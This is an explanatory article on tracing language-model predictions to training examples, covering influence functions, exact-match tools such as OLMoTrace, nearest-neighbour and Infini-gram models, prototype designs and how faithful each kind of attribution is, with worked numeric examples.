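# Language models built to trace their predictions to training examples

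## What it takes to trace a prediction to training examples

Training-data attribution means identifying which training examples are responsible for a model's output, under a stated definition of responsibility. When a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants, reproduces copyrighted text, makes a false claim or gives a harmful answer, a natural next step is to look for the training data that made the output likely, as Ley, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Prototype Language Models* (2026). Developers who found the text could remove it, correct it or pay its owner, but ordinary language models give them no direct way to find it. Some researchers have therefore designed models with a built-in link to the training text, such as a store of passages that the model searches as it predicts. The main question about these designs is whether the link leads to the examples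 that influenced the output or only to examples that look relevant.

### How a language model predicts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, which form its context. In practice the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. To write a text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

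To turn the context into probabilities, the model first runs it through the backbone, a stack of transformer layers (12 to 96 or more, according to the textbook's chapter *Transformers*). The backbone produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, z. The output head, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns z into scores. To get a token's score, or logit, the head multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in z and adds up the products. The full list of logits is Wz. Finally, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1.

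Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, the context is "The bird built a", and the backbone has produced z = (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nest | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.67 |
| house | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.24 |
| cake | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.09 |

Cross-entropy measures the error of such a prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. Here it is 0.41 if the text continues with "nest" and 2.41 if it continues with "cake". Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy. It can be read as a number of equally likely options, so a model that guessed evenly among three words would have a perplexity of 3.

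### Why a dense model cannot report its sources

Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers in W and in the backbone. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this adjusts all the weights in the network.

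The toy model shows how this affects attribution, since one training sentence changes all six numbers in the output head. Suppose the training text contains "The bird built a nest". The training rule adds a small multiple of z to the output head's row for "nest" and subtracts smaller multiples from the other two rows. With a step size of 0.1, the row for "nest" goes from (1, 1) to about (1.07, 1.03), the row for "house" from (1, 0) to (0.95, −0.02), and the row for "cake" from (0, 1) to (−0.02, 0.99).

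The model uses the same six numbers for every other context. Suppose the hidden state for "The baker iced a" is (−0.5, 2). Training on the bird sentence lowers the probability of "cake" from 0.592 to 0.584. The size of this side effect depends on how much the hidden states of the two contexts point in the same direction. A training sentence therefore has its largest effect on contexts that the backbone represents similarly, and a small effect on most of the rest. In a real model, the training step also changes the backbone, which changes the hidden states of later contexts.

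By the end of training, each parameter is its starting value plus the sum of a very long series of such steps, and the individual steps cannot be recovered from that sum. A complete log of the steps would be of limited help, because each step depended on the parameters produced by all the earlier ones. Without the bird sentence, every later step would have been a little different. Scale makes tracing even harder. Llama 3.1 405B, which Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

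This ordinary kind of model is called a dense model. Its predictions pass through shared parameters, and no part of it belongs to particular examples. A dense model can name a source, but it predicts the name from the same parameters, so the name may be wrong in the same ways as any other prediction.

Even perfect bookkeeping would leave another difficulty. Ley and colleagues point out that many behaviours come from broad patterns across billions of tokens, not from a single memorised passage. A model probably learns to write *a* before *nest* from an enormous number of sentences, each contributing almost nothing. In such a case, a short list of examples can mislead even if every example on it is relevant.

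### Attribution after training and attribution by construction

Most research is on post-hoc attribution, which traces the predictions of a dense model that has already been trained and was not designed to support tracing. Influence functions, the best-known tool, use gradients and curvature to estimate how an output would change if a training example were given more or less weight in training. Methods that need less compute look for training texts whose hidden states resemble those of the output, or for texts that share its wording.

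These methods often disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. The methods drew on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and overlapping words. Methods that shared a source produced moderately similar rankings of the training data. Agreement between methods with different sources was low and varied by task, but it was stable across models. Earlier studies had found that similarity methods could replace gradient methods, which need much more compute, for tasks such as tracing a fact. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is consistent with low agreement because two methods can often agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing about the ranking of the whole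 training set.

Disagreement shows that the methods cannot all be measuring the same thing, but it does not show which of them is right or that post-hoc attribution must fail. The natural way to check a method is against the retraining counterfactual, which is what the model would have predicted if its developers had trained it without certain examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a post-hoc method that adjusts one copy of a model by gradient descent and another by gradient ascent, then compares the loss on training samples under the two copies. The paper also describes training models from scratch as a check and reports strong agreement with the method's results. Post-hoc methods can therefore be tested, but the test requires extra training runs.

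The alternative is attribution by construction, which a user reads from parts designed into the model, such as a searchable store of training text. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the same split across all research on explaining models. The post-hoc school holds that black-box models can be explained, however hard that may be, while the intrinsic school holds that only models designed to be explained can be. Decision trees and linear regression are the classical intrinsic models, since a person can directly read the rules or weights that make the prediction.

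### The case for interpretable design

The best-known argument for the intrinsic side comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) to deploying an opaque model in a court or a hospital and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She reasons that if the explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model and nobody would need the opaque one, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one prediction in ten and users can't tell which one, they have little reason to trust it for any prediction.

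Matching outputs is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin answers that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. She does not claim to know how COMPAS works, only that the fitted model could not show whether it depends on race.

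Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models predict less well, calling the trade-off a myth, at least as a general law. She points to data from Broward County, Florida, on which three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. She also argues that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can read. This argument is suggestive but not a proof, and her firmest evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something. Text has no such columns, so how much accuracy a language model loses by being interpretable has to be measured. Madsen and colleagues also raise the practical objection that companies want general-purpose models off the shelf, and few have the expertise to build interpretable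 ones.

Rudin's argument also needs some adjustment before it applies to training data. She objects to stand-ins that imitate how a model gets from input to output, whereas attribution concerns how training produced the model. Retraining without an example is an experiment rather than an imitation, so the objection that "explanations must be wrong" doesn't apply to it. The case against post-hoc attribution rests on the computation such experiments require and on the errors of the approximations that replace them.

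For complex data such as images, where short rules don't work, Rudin recommends case-based reasoning, which judges a new case by its similarity to known cases. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-authored, applies this principle in ProtoPNet, an image classifier trained to distinguish 200 bird species. An ordinary image network first turns each patch of a photograph into a vector. The model then measures the distance from each patch's vector to a set of prototypes, ten per species, which are learned vectors that represent typical parts such as a head or a wing bar. Smaller distances give higher similarity scores, and a weighted sum of these scores gives each species its logit. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match to a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, while the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

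During training, the procedure also moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so a person can view the prototype as a piece of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the same network without prototypes. Unlike a heat map drawn afterwards, the similarity scores in their explanation are steps in the calculation, so changing them changes the classification.

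### Four designs for language

Researchers have built links to training data into language models in four main ways. A model with stored text searches a datastore, a collection of training passages or their hidden states, and uses the closest entries when it predicts. A prototype model, such as Ley and colleagues' PRISM, rebuilds each hidden state from a few learned vectors that lie close to the hidden states of similar training contexts. A concept model, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through labelled topics and styles and also searches for training text that resembles the output. A source-naming model learns during training to link information to the names of the training documents that contained it.

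Guide Labs was involved in two of the four. Three of the PRISM paper's four authors list the company as an affiliation, and the project began during an internship there.

### When a built-in explanation misleads

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what happens when someone changes or removes the thing it names. An explanation built into a model is not necessarily faithful. Madsen and colleagues give the example of attention in older language networks. Attention is a weighted sum, so its weights show exactly how much each internal vector contributes. Researchers also used the weights to measure the importance of each word, which was unreliable because the black-box network that produced the vectors could have mixed several words into each one.

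Prototypes have the same weakness. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and showed that the explanations could be corrupted while the classifications stayed correct. After they added noise too faint for a person to see, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach with high similarity. In a second experiment, they applied JPEG compression to the images of 100 randomly chosen species before training. The prototypes then matched compressed test images well, but the scores dropped sharply on the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The network was relying on compression artefacts, which a person could not have known from the bird parts it displayed.

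The failure in the compression experiment is more worrying for ordinary use, because it requires only a dataset from mixed sources, while the failure in the noise experiment requires an attacker. Both experiments used images, and Hoffmann and colleagues present them as a caution rather than a refutation. Extra training against such noise made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. The same problem can arise outside images, because the backbone determines which hidden vectors count as similar, and a person who looks at the matched examples may see a different likeness from the one that produced the score.

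A display of stored training examples can accurately show what contributed to a prediction's calculation and still be wrong about which examples mattered in training. Suppose a language model predicts "nest" after "The bird built a" and displays a stored sentence about a wren as its closest match. The match may be real and may even supply part of the logit. But the backbone learned to place the two sentences close together from the whole training set, perhaps mostly from encyclopedia articles about birds that the display never shows. Deleting the wren sentence and retraining might change nothing, because a sentence about a robin would take its place, while deleting the articles might change the prediction a good deal.

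*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines training-data attribution for Guide Labs' model as retrieving the examples that the model represents most similarly to its output. The paper explicitly makes no claim about influence, which would require estimating the effects of retraining. The retrieved examples can show a user what a passage resembles, but a user deciding which document to delete needs evidence that deleting it would change the output.

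## Choosing the question the attribution must answer

The question "Which training data caused this output?" has at least five meanings, and each can lead to a different document. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A language model completes "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris", and a post-hoc method called TrackStar searches a large collection of web text for the examples that most influenced the answer. Its first result begins "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter born in Paris". The table shows what each meaning could lead to for the same output, though only the TrackStar passage is real.

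| What the user wants to know | Possible answer for "Paris" |
|---|---|
| What would change if developers retrained the model without the example? | Nothing for any single document, because other biographies of David give his birthplace |
| How would this trained model respond if the example had slightly more or less weight? | The passage about David that TrackStar found |
| Which internal parts tied to training examples raised the logit? | A prototype for sentences about birthplaces, which raises the logits of many cities |
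| Which training text resembles the output? | A passage about another French painter, born in Lyon |
| Which training text matches the output word for word? | A page about someone else who "was born in the city of Paris" |

The questions also differ in how much computation they take to answer. Retraining takes a new training run for each set of examples, and reweighting takes gradients for the whole training set. Answering the question about internal parts requires a model designed for attribution. Searching for similar text takes less computation, but Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that the vectors it uses usually come from models not trained for attribution, which limits how faithful the results can be. Exact matching doesn't use the model at all, so two models that wrote the same sentence would get the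 same matches even if they had learned to write it in different ways.

### Exact matching with OLMoTrace

The largest exact-matching system, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens. Most of its developers work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its Olmo language models. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. A program can search this list by halving the remaining range at each step, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The system finds the longest stretches of the model's output that occur verbatim in the training text, then ranks the documents containing them with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

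Ai2 cautiously describes the tool as a way to inspect where a model "may have learned" a sequence of words. It went further in its later announcement of Olmo 3, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, promising that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Matching can't show why, because a long match may be a common phrase, and a document that taught the model the same fact in other words won't appear.

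The matches can also miss the part of an output that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision's share is small presumably because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, but users still have almost no matches for tracing the judgement itself.

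### How influence functions work

Influence functions, which answer the question about reweighting, come from statistics. Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The derivation starts from a model whose parameters minimize the average training loss. At that minimum, the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, is zero.

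Now give one training example a small extra weight, ε. The gradient becomes ε · g_train, where g_train is the gradient of that example's own loss, so the old parameters are no longer at the lowest point. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The move that brings the gradient back to zero is therefore −ε · H⁻¹ · g_train. To find the effect on an output, multiply this move by g_test, the gradient of the loss on that output. Leaving out −ε, which is the same for every example, gives the influence score:

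g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would make the output more likely, and that removing the example would make the output less likely. The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature of the training loss, so in directions where the loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient from one example moves the parameters a long way.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with H = diag(1, 0.01), so the loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first parameter than the second. The output's gradient is g_test = (1, 1), example A's is (2, 0), and example B's is (0, 0.03).

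| Curvature used for the second parameter | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, the true value | 2 | 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 |
| 0.02, a misjudged value | 2 | 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 |
| 1, which amounts to no correction | 2 | 0.03 |

B is the more influential example, but an error of 0.01 in one entry of the Hessian puts A first.

A standard bound from linear algebra shows how large such errors can get. Write x for the correct value of H⁻¹ · g_train and x̂ for the value computed with a Hessian that is wrong by E. Then

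‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x̂‖ ≤ κ · ‖E‖ / ‖H‖

where κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Here κ is 100 and the Hessian is wrong by 1% of its size, so the result can be wrong by up to 100% of the estimate. Example B reaches the limit, with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 1.5.

The Hessians of large neural networks are badly conditioned, and some of their curvatures may be zero or negative, which breaks the formula. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no negative curvatures, and add a small constant λ to every curvature. Adding this constant, which is called damping, lowers the condition number but also changes the answer. In the example, damping of 0.01 turns the curvatures into 1.01 and 0.02 and the scores into 1.98 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking, as the misjudged curvature did.

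Damping also determines how long the calculation takes. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) studied a common method that approaches H⁻¹ · g in small steps. The number of steps grows with (λ_max + λ) / λ, where λ_max is the largest curvature and the ratio is the highest condition number the damped matrix can have. They estimated λ_max at about 1,600 for Llama-1 7B and 5,600 for Mistral 7B. With λ = 5, they recommend at least 1,000 and 2,000 steps respectively. Ley and colleagues try to avoid this problem in their prototype model by computing influence over prototypes instead of all the parameters.

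### Making the calculation affordable

Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian directly takes about np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method for language models approximates it.

EK-FAC leaves out the curvature between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature using two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the size of the curvature along the directions these matrices define. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices together have only two million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first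 paper to apply EK-FAC influence scores to language models, using four models with at least 810 million parameters each.

*TRAK* (2023) instead shortens each gradient to a much smaller list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. It then estimates the curvature from these short gradients and averages the scores over several trained models. Once the short gradients are stored, a user can run many queries against them. Making the gradients shorter reduces loading time but also makes the scores less accurate.

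Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, cut the time spent loading gradients by storing each shortened gradient as the product of two thin matrices. In one comparison with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, an earlier method took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients, while LoRIF took 7 seconds. They also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples. Those examples came from fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, so the result doesn't show that LoRIF can score a full pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

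### Why retraining can give a different answer

Even an accurate influence score can differ from the effect of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the difference to five sources. Three of them reflect a different question rather than a mistake:

- Retraining normally starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move from the present ones.
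- Damping holds the parameters close to where they are.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so more training would change the model even with the same data.

The remaining two are real errors, which come from treating the model's response as linear and from solving for H⁻¹ · g inexactly. For most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences. They conclude that influence functions are fairly good at predicting a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the model would respond if an example lost weight while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues validated their scores for language models against this function, so their check supports the scores as estimates of the effect of reweighting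 but not of retraining.

Other evidence is less favourable, even on reweighting. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, measured sensitivity by training finished models a little further. Influence functions approximated the results stably, but less well than the researchers had expected.

Retraining on the same data produces a different model each time, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that the effect of an example is a change in the distribution of possible outputs. Suppose every model trained with a certain example gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, while half the models trained without it give 0.9 and the other half 0.5. Removing the example leaves the average unchanged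 but makes any one model's output much less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found real examples that changed the distribution a great deal without necessarily changing its average. A single retrained model can't reveal such an effect, and it may also show a difference that is due only to chance.

### How well the best post-hoc methods predict retraining

The most direct way to learn the effects of retraining is to retrain many times. The datamodels method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its subset. In a linear datamodel, the weight of each example is its attribution. The method needs far too many training runs for a large language model, but it led to the linear datamodeling score, the usual test for methods that need less compute.

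Researchers compute the linear datamodeling score by retraining the model many times, each time with a different random part of the training set removed, and recording its loss on a chosen output. They also use the attribution method to predict each loss, usually by adding up the examples' attribution scores. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

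Scores were modest until 2025, when Wang, Nguyen and colleagues raised them with ASTRA, described in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC approximation and refines it over a few hundred steps. It scored about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged over several trained models. For an image network with convolutional layers, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues also found that the low-curvature directions were essential to good estimates. This fits the toy example, where all of B's influence came from such a direction.

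*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score by dropping the approximate Hessian. It works backwards through every step of the training run and computes exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have changed the final output. After a random 1% of the data was removed, it scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

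These results depend on asking a narrower question, which is how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so chance plays no part. TRAK and EK-FAC normally predict an average over training runs, and this difference may explain some of the gap in scores. The scores also fall as the share of data removed grows towards 20%, because the linear estimate no longer holds. Attributing each output takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the training procedure may need changes so that the model varies smoothly with the data. MAGIC is the strongest post-hoc alternative to attribution by construction for a few important outputs of a fine-tuned model, but it takes too much computation to explain every answer of a chatbot.

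### Whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones

A high linear datamodeling score shows that summed attribution scores predict the effects of large random removals well, but the first few examples, which are usually all that users see, could still be poor. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these top examples on small models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names that together state a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then selected test sentences that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, and checked whether influence functions would find the removed sentences.

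To focus on the property, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version. For one construction, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property. For reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), the best figure was 30%, while plain BM25 reached 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

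The scores may be right despite the low figures for facts. With the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may predict "Paris" partly because the word is common, and sentences that mention only Paris would contribute to that prediction. The experiment also did not isolate facts well, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Still, a user looking for the training sentences that state a fact will often not find them in the list.

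Influence scores have also passed an experimental test on language models in pretraining. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan looked for the training samples behind attention heads with a recognisable function in the Pythia models. Removing or adding a small share of the high-influence samples significantly changed how these heads emerged, while doing the same with random samples did not.

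### Attributing a capability to regions of the corpus

Scores that are too noisy for single documents may still be informative when researchers average them over thousands. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for OLMo3-7B, one of Ai2's open models. They sorted its pretraining documents into 576 categories (24 topics by 24 formats) and sampled 5.68 million documents. They then used TrackStar to estimate each sampled document's influence on the model's answers to four benchmarks, and averaged the results within each category.

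SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, had a different pattern of influence across the categories from the other three benchmarks, which cover science reasoning, social-science knowledge and STEM knowledge. Its pattern had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with theirs, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), the SocialIQA answers drew unusually heavily on narrative and interpersonal writing, including literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads.

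The researchers then tested the result by unlearning, which changes a finished model to make it forget chosen text. They compared forgetting the high-influence documents with forgetting random documents from the same topics, in 72 matched pairs per benchmark. SocialIQA accuracy fell by a median of 1.60 percentage points more when the model forgot the high-influence documents. The extra drop was only 0.20 points for STEM knowledge and 0.17 for social-science knowledge, and both confidence intervals included zero. For science reasoning, forgetting random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

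The unlearning test therefore gives clear support on one of the four benchmarks. It differs from retraining, since a model made to forget a text may not behave like one never trained on it. The study took about 37,000 GPU-hours. Matlin and colleagues make no claim about individual documents, and their results are best read as evidence that influence scores can identify broad regions of a corpus that support some abilities.

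### Which question suits which task

A developer who is debugging a model usually wants the next version to behave better, so the question is what retraining on different data would change, on average over training runs. Influence scores can supply a shortlist of examples to test, which is most useful when people can read the examples and see the fault. For example, Ai2 describes how the company Goodfire traced part of a safety problem in Olmo to training examples that paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, where the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply with a harmful request. To repair the model immediately, without retraining, a developer would instead need to know which internal parts raised the logit, and the model would need to have parts that can be switched off.

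Copyright cases call for exact matching first, because it produces evidence of copying that anyone can check. Exact matching fails when the copy has small changes, so a search for similar text is a sensible second step. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions, where every new name breaks a match. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than HST on a 100-point scale that measures how near the top the true source ranks. Deciding how much to pay each author requires measuring influence, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair compensation.

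A request to delete personal data raises the questions of where the data appears in the training set and whether it still affects the model after removal. Matching and similarity searches can find the copies, but only a comparison with a model trained without them can show whether their effect is gone. A low influence score for one copy would be weak evidence of this if other copies remain. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) lists the "right to be forgotten" among the reasons for developing unlearning.

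A user checking a fact needs a document that supports or contradicts the claim, and it matters little where the model learned it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier call this task "pinpoint provenance" and test it with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so they know which article contains each answer. Chang and colleagues found, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, that BM25, an ordinary search method, was better than the attribution method TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact. In the Jacques-Louis David example, a biography that names his birthplace would help a reader check the answer even if deleting it from the training data would not have changed the model.

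## Predicting directly from stored training text

A language model can search its training text while it predicts and use the passages it finds to calculate the probability of the next token. The calculation adds up the passages' contributions, so we can see how much each passage added. Such models differ in how they match passages to the context and in how much of the prediction comes from an ordinary dense model.

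### The nearest-neighbour language model

In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues built the best-known design, kNN-LM, on top of a trained language model. They ran the model once over a collection of text, which can be its own training set. For every token, they stored the token and the model's internal vector for the context before it. One entry from the sentence "Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris" would pair the vector for "Jacques-Louis David was born in" with the token "Paris". WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, gave 103 million entries.

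To predict a token, kNN-LM computes the vector for the new context and finds the k stored vectors closest to it. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it in the text. A neighbour at distance d has a weight of e^(−d), where d is the squared straight-line distance between the two vectors, and the model then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Adding up the weights behind each token gives the probabilities p_kNN, which the model mixes with the base model's own probabilities, p_LM:

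p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM

Khandelwal and colleagues chose the mixing weight λ by trying different values on held-out text. On WikiText-103, 0.25 worked best.

Suppose that k is 3, λ is 0.25 and the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40.

| Neighbour's next token | Distance | e^(−d) | Share of the vote | Share × 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.368 | 0.422 | 0.106 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.368 | 0.422 | 0.106 |
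| Lyon | 2 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.039 |

The two Paris neighbours together add 0.211, and the base model adds 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, so "Paris" has a final probability of 0.511. The stored examples supply 0.211 / 0.511 of this, or about 41%. The other 59% comes from the base model's parameters, which kNN-LM cannot trace to training examples.

These shares add up exactly to the prediction, but they don't measure the effect of removing an entry. If someone deleted one Paris entry and no other neighbour took its place, the remaining Paris entry would gain weight. The probability of "Paris" would then fall to 0.483, a drop of 0.028 rather than 0.106. The base model's 0.40 would not change, even if the model had learned it partly from the deleted sentence. When the datastore holds the training set, each sentence affects the prediction through both the base model's training and the datastore, and the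 shares measure only the datastore's part.

The shares also depend on settings that developers tune for accuracy. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses kNN-LMs to study how models handle the grammar of sentences with rare words. It divides each distance by a temperature before computing the weight. With the same three neighbours, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the share for "Paris" from 84% to 94%.

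### Why a datastore helps a model that has already seen the text

With the training set as its datastore, kNN-LM lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the base model had already trained on the same text. To find out where the gain came from, Khandelwal and colleagues tried replacing the datastore with each of two other models. Mixing in a model that counts short word sequences improved perplexity by only about 0.2. Mixing in a network trained until it had memorised the whole training set improved it by just 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore on the same validation text. The researchers conjecture that language models are better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what comes next, and that forcing a network to memorise the text harms its ability to recognise similar contexts.

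One of the paper's examples shows the method at its best. In a test passage about the rugby player Joseph Warbrick and the touring team he organised, the words "Having made a significant impact on the" are followed by "development". The base model gave this word a probability of 0.124. In the datastore's prediction, 99.8% of the weight was on a single training sentence about Warbrick's lasting impact, in which "development" also follows "impact on the". Other stored sentences containing "impact on the" were about other subjects and had almost no weight. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probability would be 0.34, and about 73% of it would come from that one sentence about Warbrick.

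Other predictions have no such clear source. In a passage about a mushroom, the four neighbours shown in the paper each had between 2% and 3% of the vote, each for a different word. The main experiments used 1,024 neighbours per prediction, so a complete explanation of a single token could list 1,024 passages. With only eight neighbours, the model still beat the best earlier models on WikiText-103, though by a smaller margin, so developers can trade some accuracy for shorter explanations.

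### Infini-gram and exact matches of any length

An n-gram model counts which tokens followed the last few words in a corpus, and needs no vectors to find matches. Older n-gram models usually used sequences of no more than five tokens, because tables of longer sequences take up too much space. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Infini-gram* with a suffix array, the same kind of index that OLMoTrace uses. Infini-gram finds the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus. It then calculates the probability of a token by dividing the number of times the token follows that ending by the number of times the ending occurs.

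Suppose the context is "Yesterday the bird built a", and the longest ending of it that appears in the corpus is "the bird built a". If that phrase occurs four times, three times before "nest" and once before "house", then "nest" gets 0.75, "house" gets 0.25 and every other token gets zero. Each occurrence is at a known position in a document, so a user can trace the whole distribution to its sources.

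The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total. Liu and colleagues tested the method on human-written documents with an index of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public training corpus, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Infini-gram gave the true next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-token model. When the matched ending had at least 15 tokens, this rose above 75%. The method was good at completing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name, probably because a short match leaves out relevant context.

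Assigning zero probability to even one true token would make perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues mix Infini-gram's predictions with those of a neural model, in the same way as kNN-LM. They use one mixing weight for contexts with only one continuation in the corpus and another for the rest. With an index of 1.8 trillion tokens, the mixture lowered the test perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95. As with kNN-LM, only part of each prediction is traceable, in this case the part that comes from the counts.

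The gains were largest when the indexed text was new to the neural model. With the Pile as the index, perplexity fell from 14.61 to 9.93 for GPT-2 1.6B, which had trained on other text, but only from 8.61 to 7.36 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had trained on the Pile. This matters for attribution because the matched documents are training data for the whole mixture only with GPT-Neo. With GPT-2, they supplied the counts but were not used to train the network.

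### Matching text in the prompt

In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) tried to build an accurate model without an opaque neural component by combining Infini-gram's kind of matching with a hand-built induction head. In a transformer, an induction head is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current words in the prompt and predicts whatever followed them. If a story has mentioned "Doctor Okafor" once, the head makes "Okafor" likely the next time "Doctor" appears.

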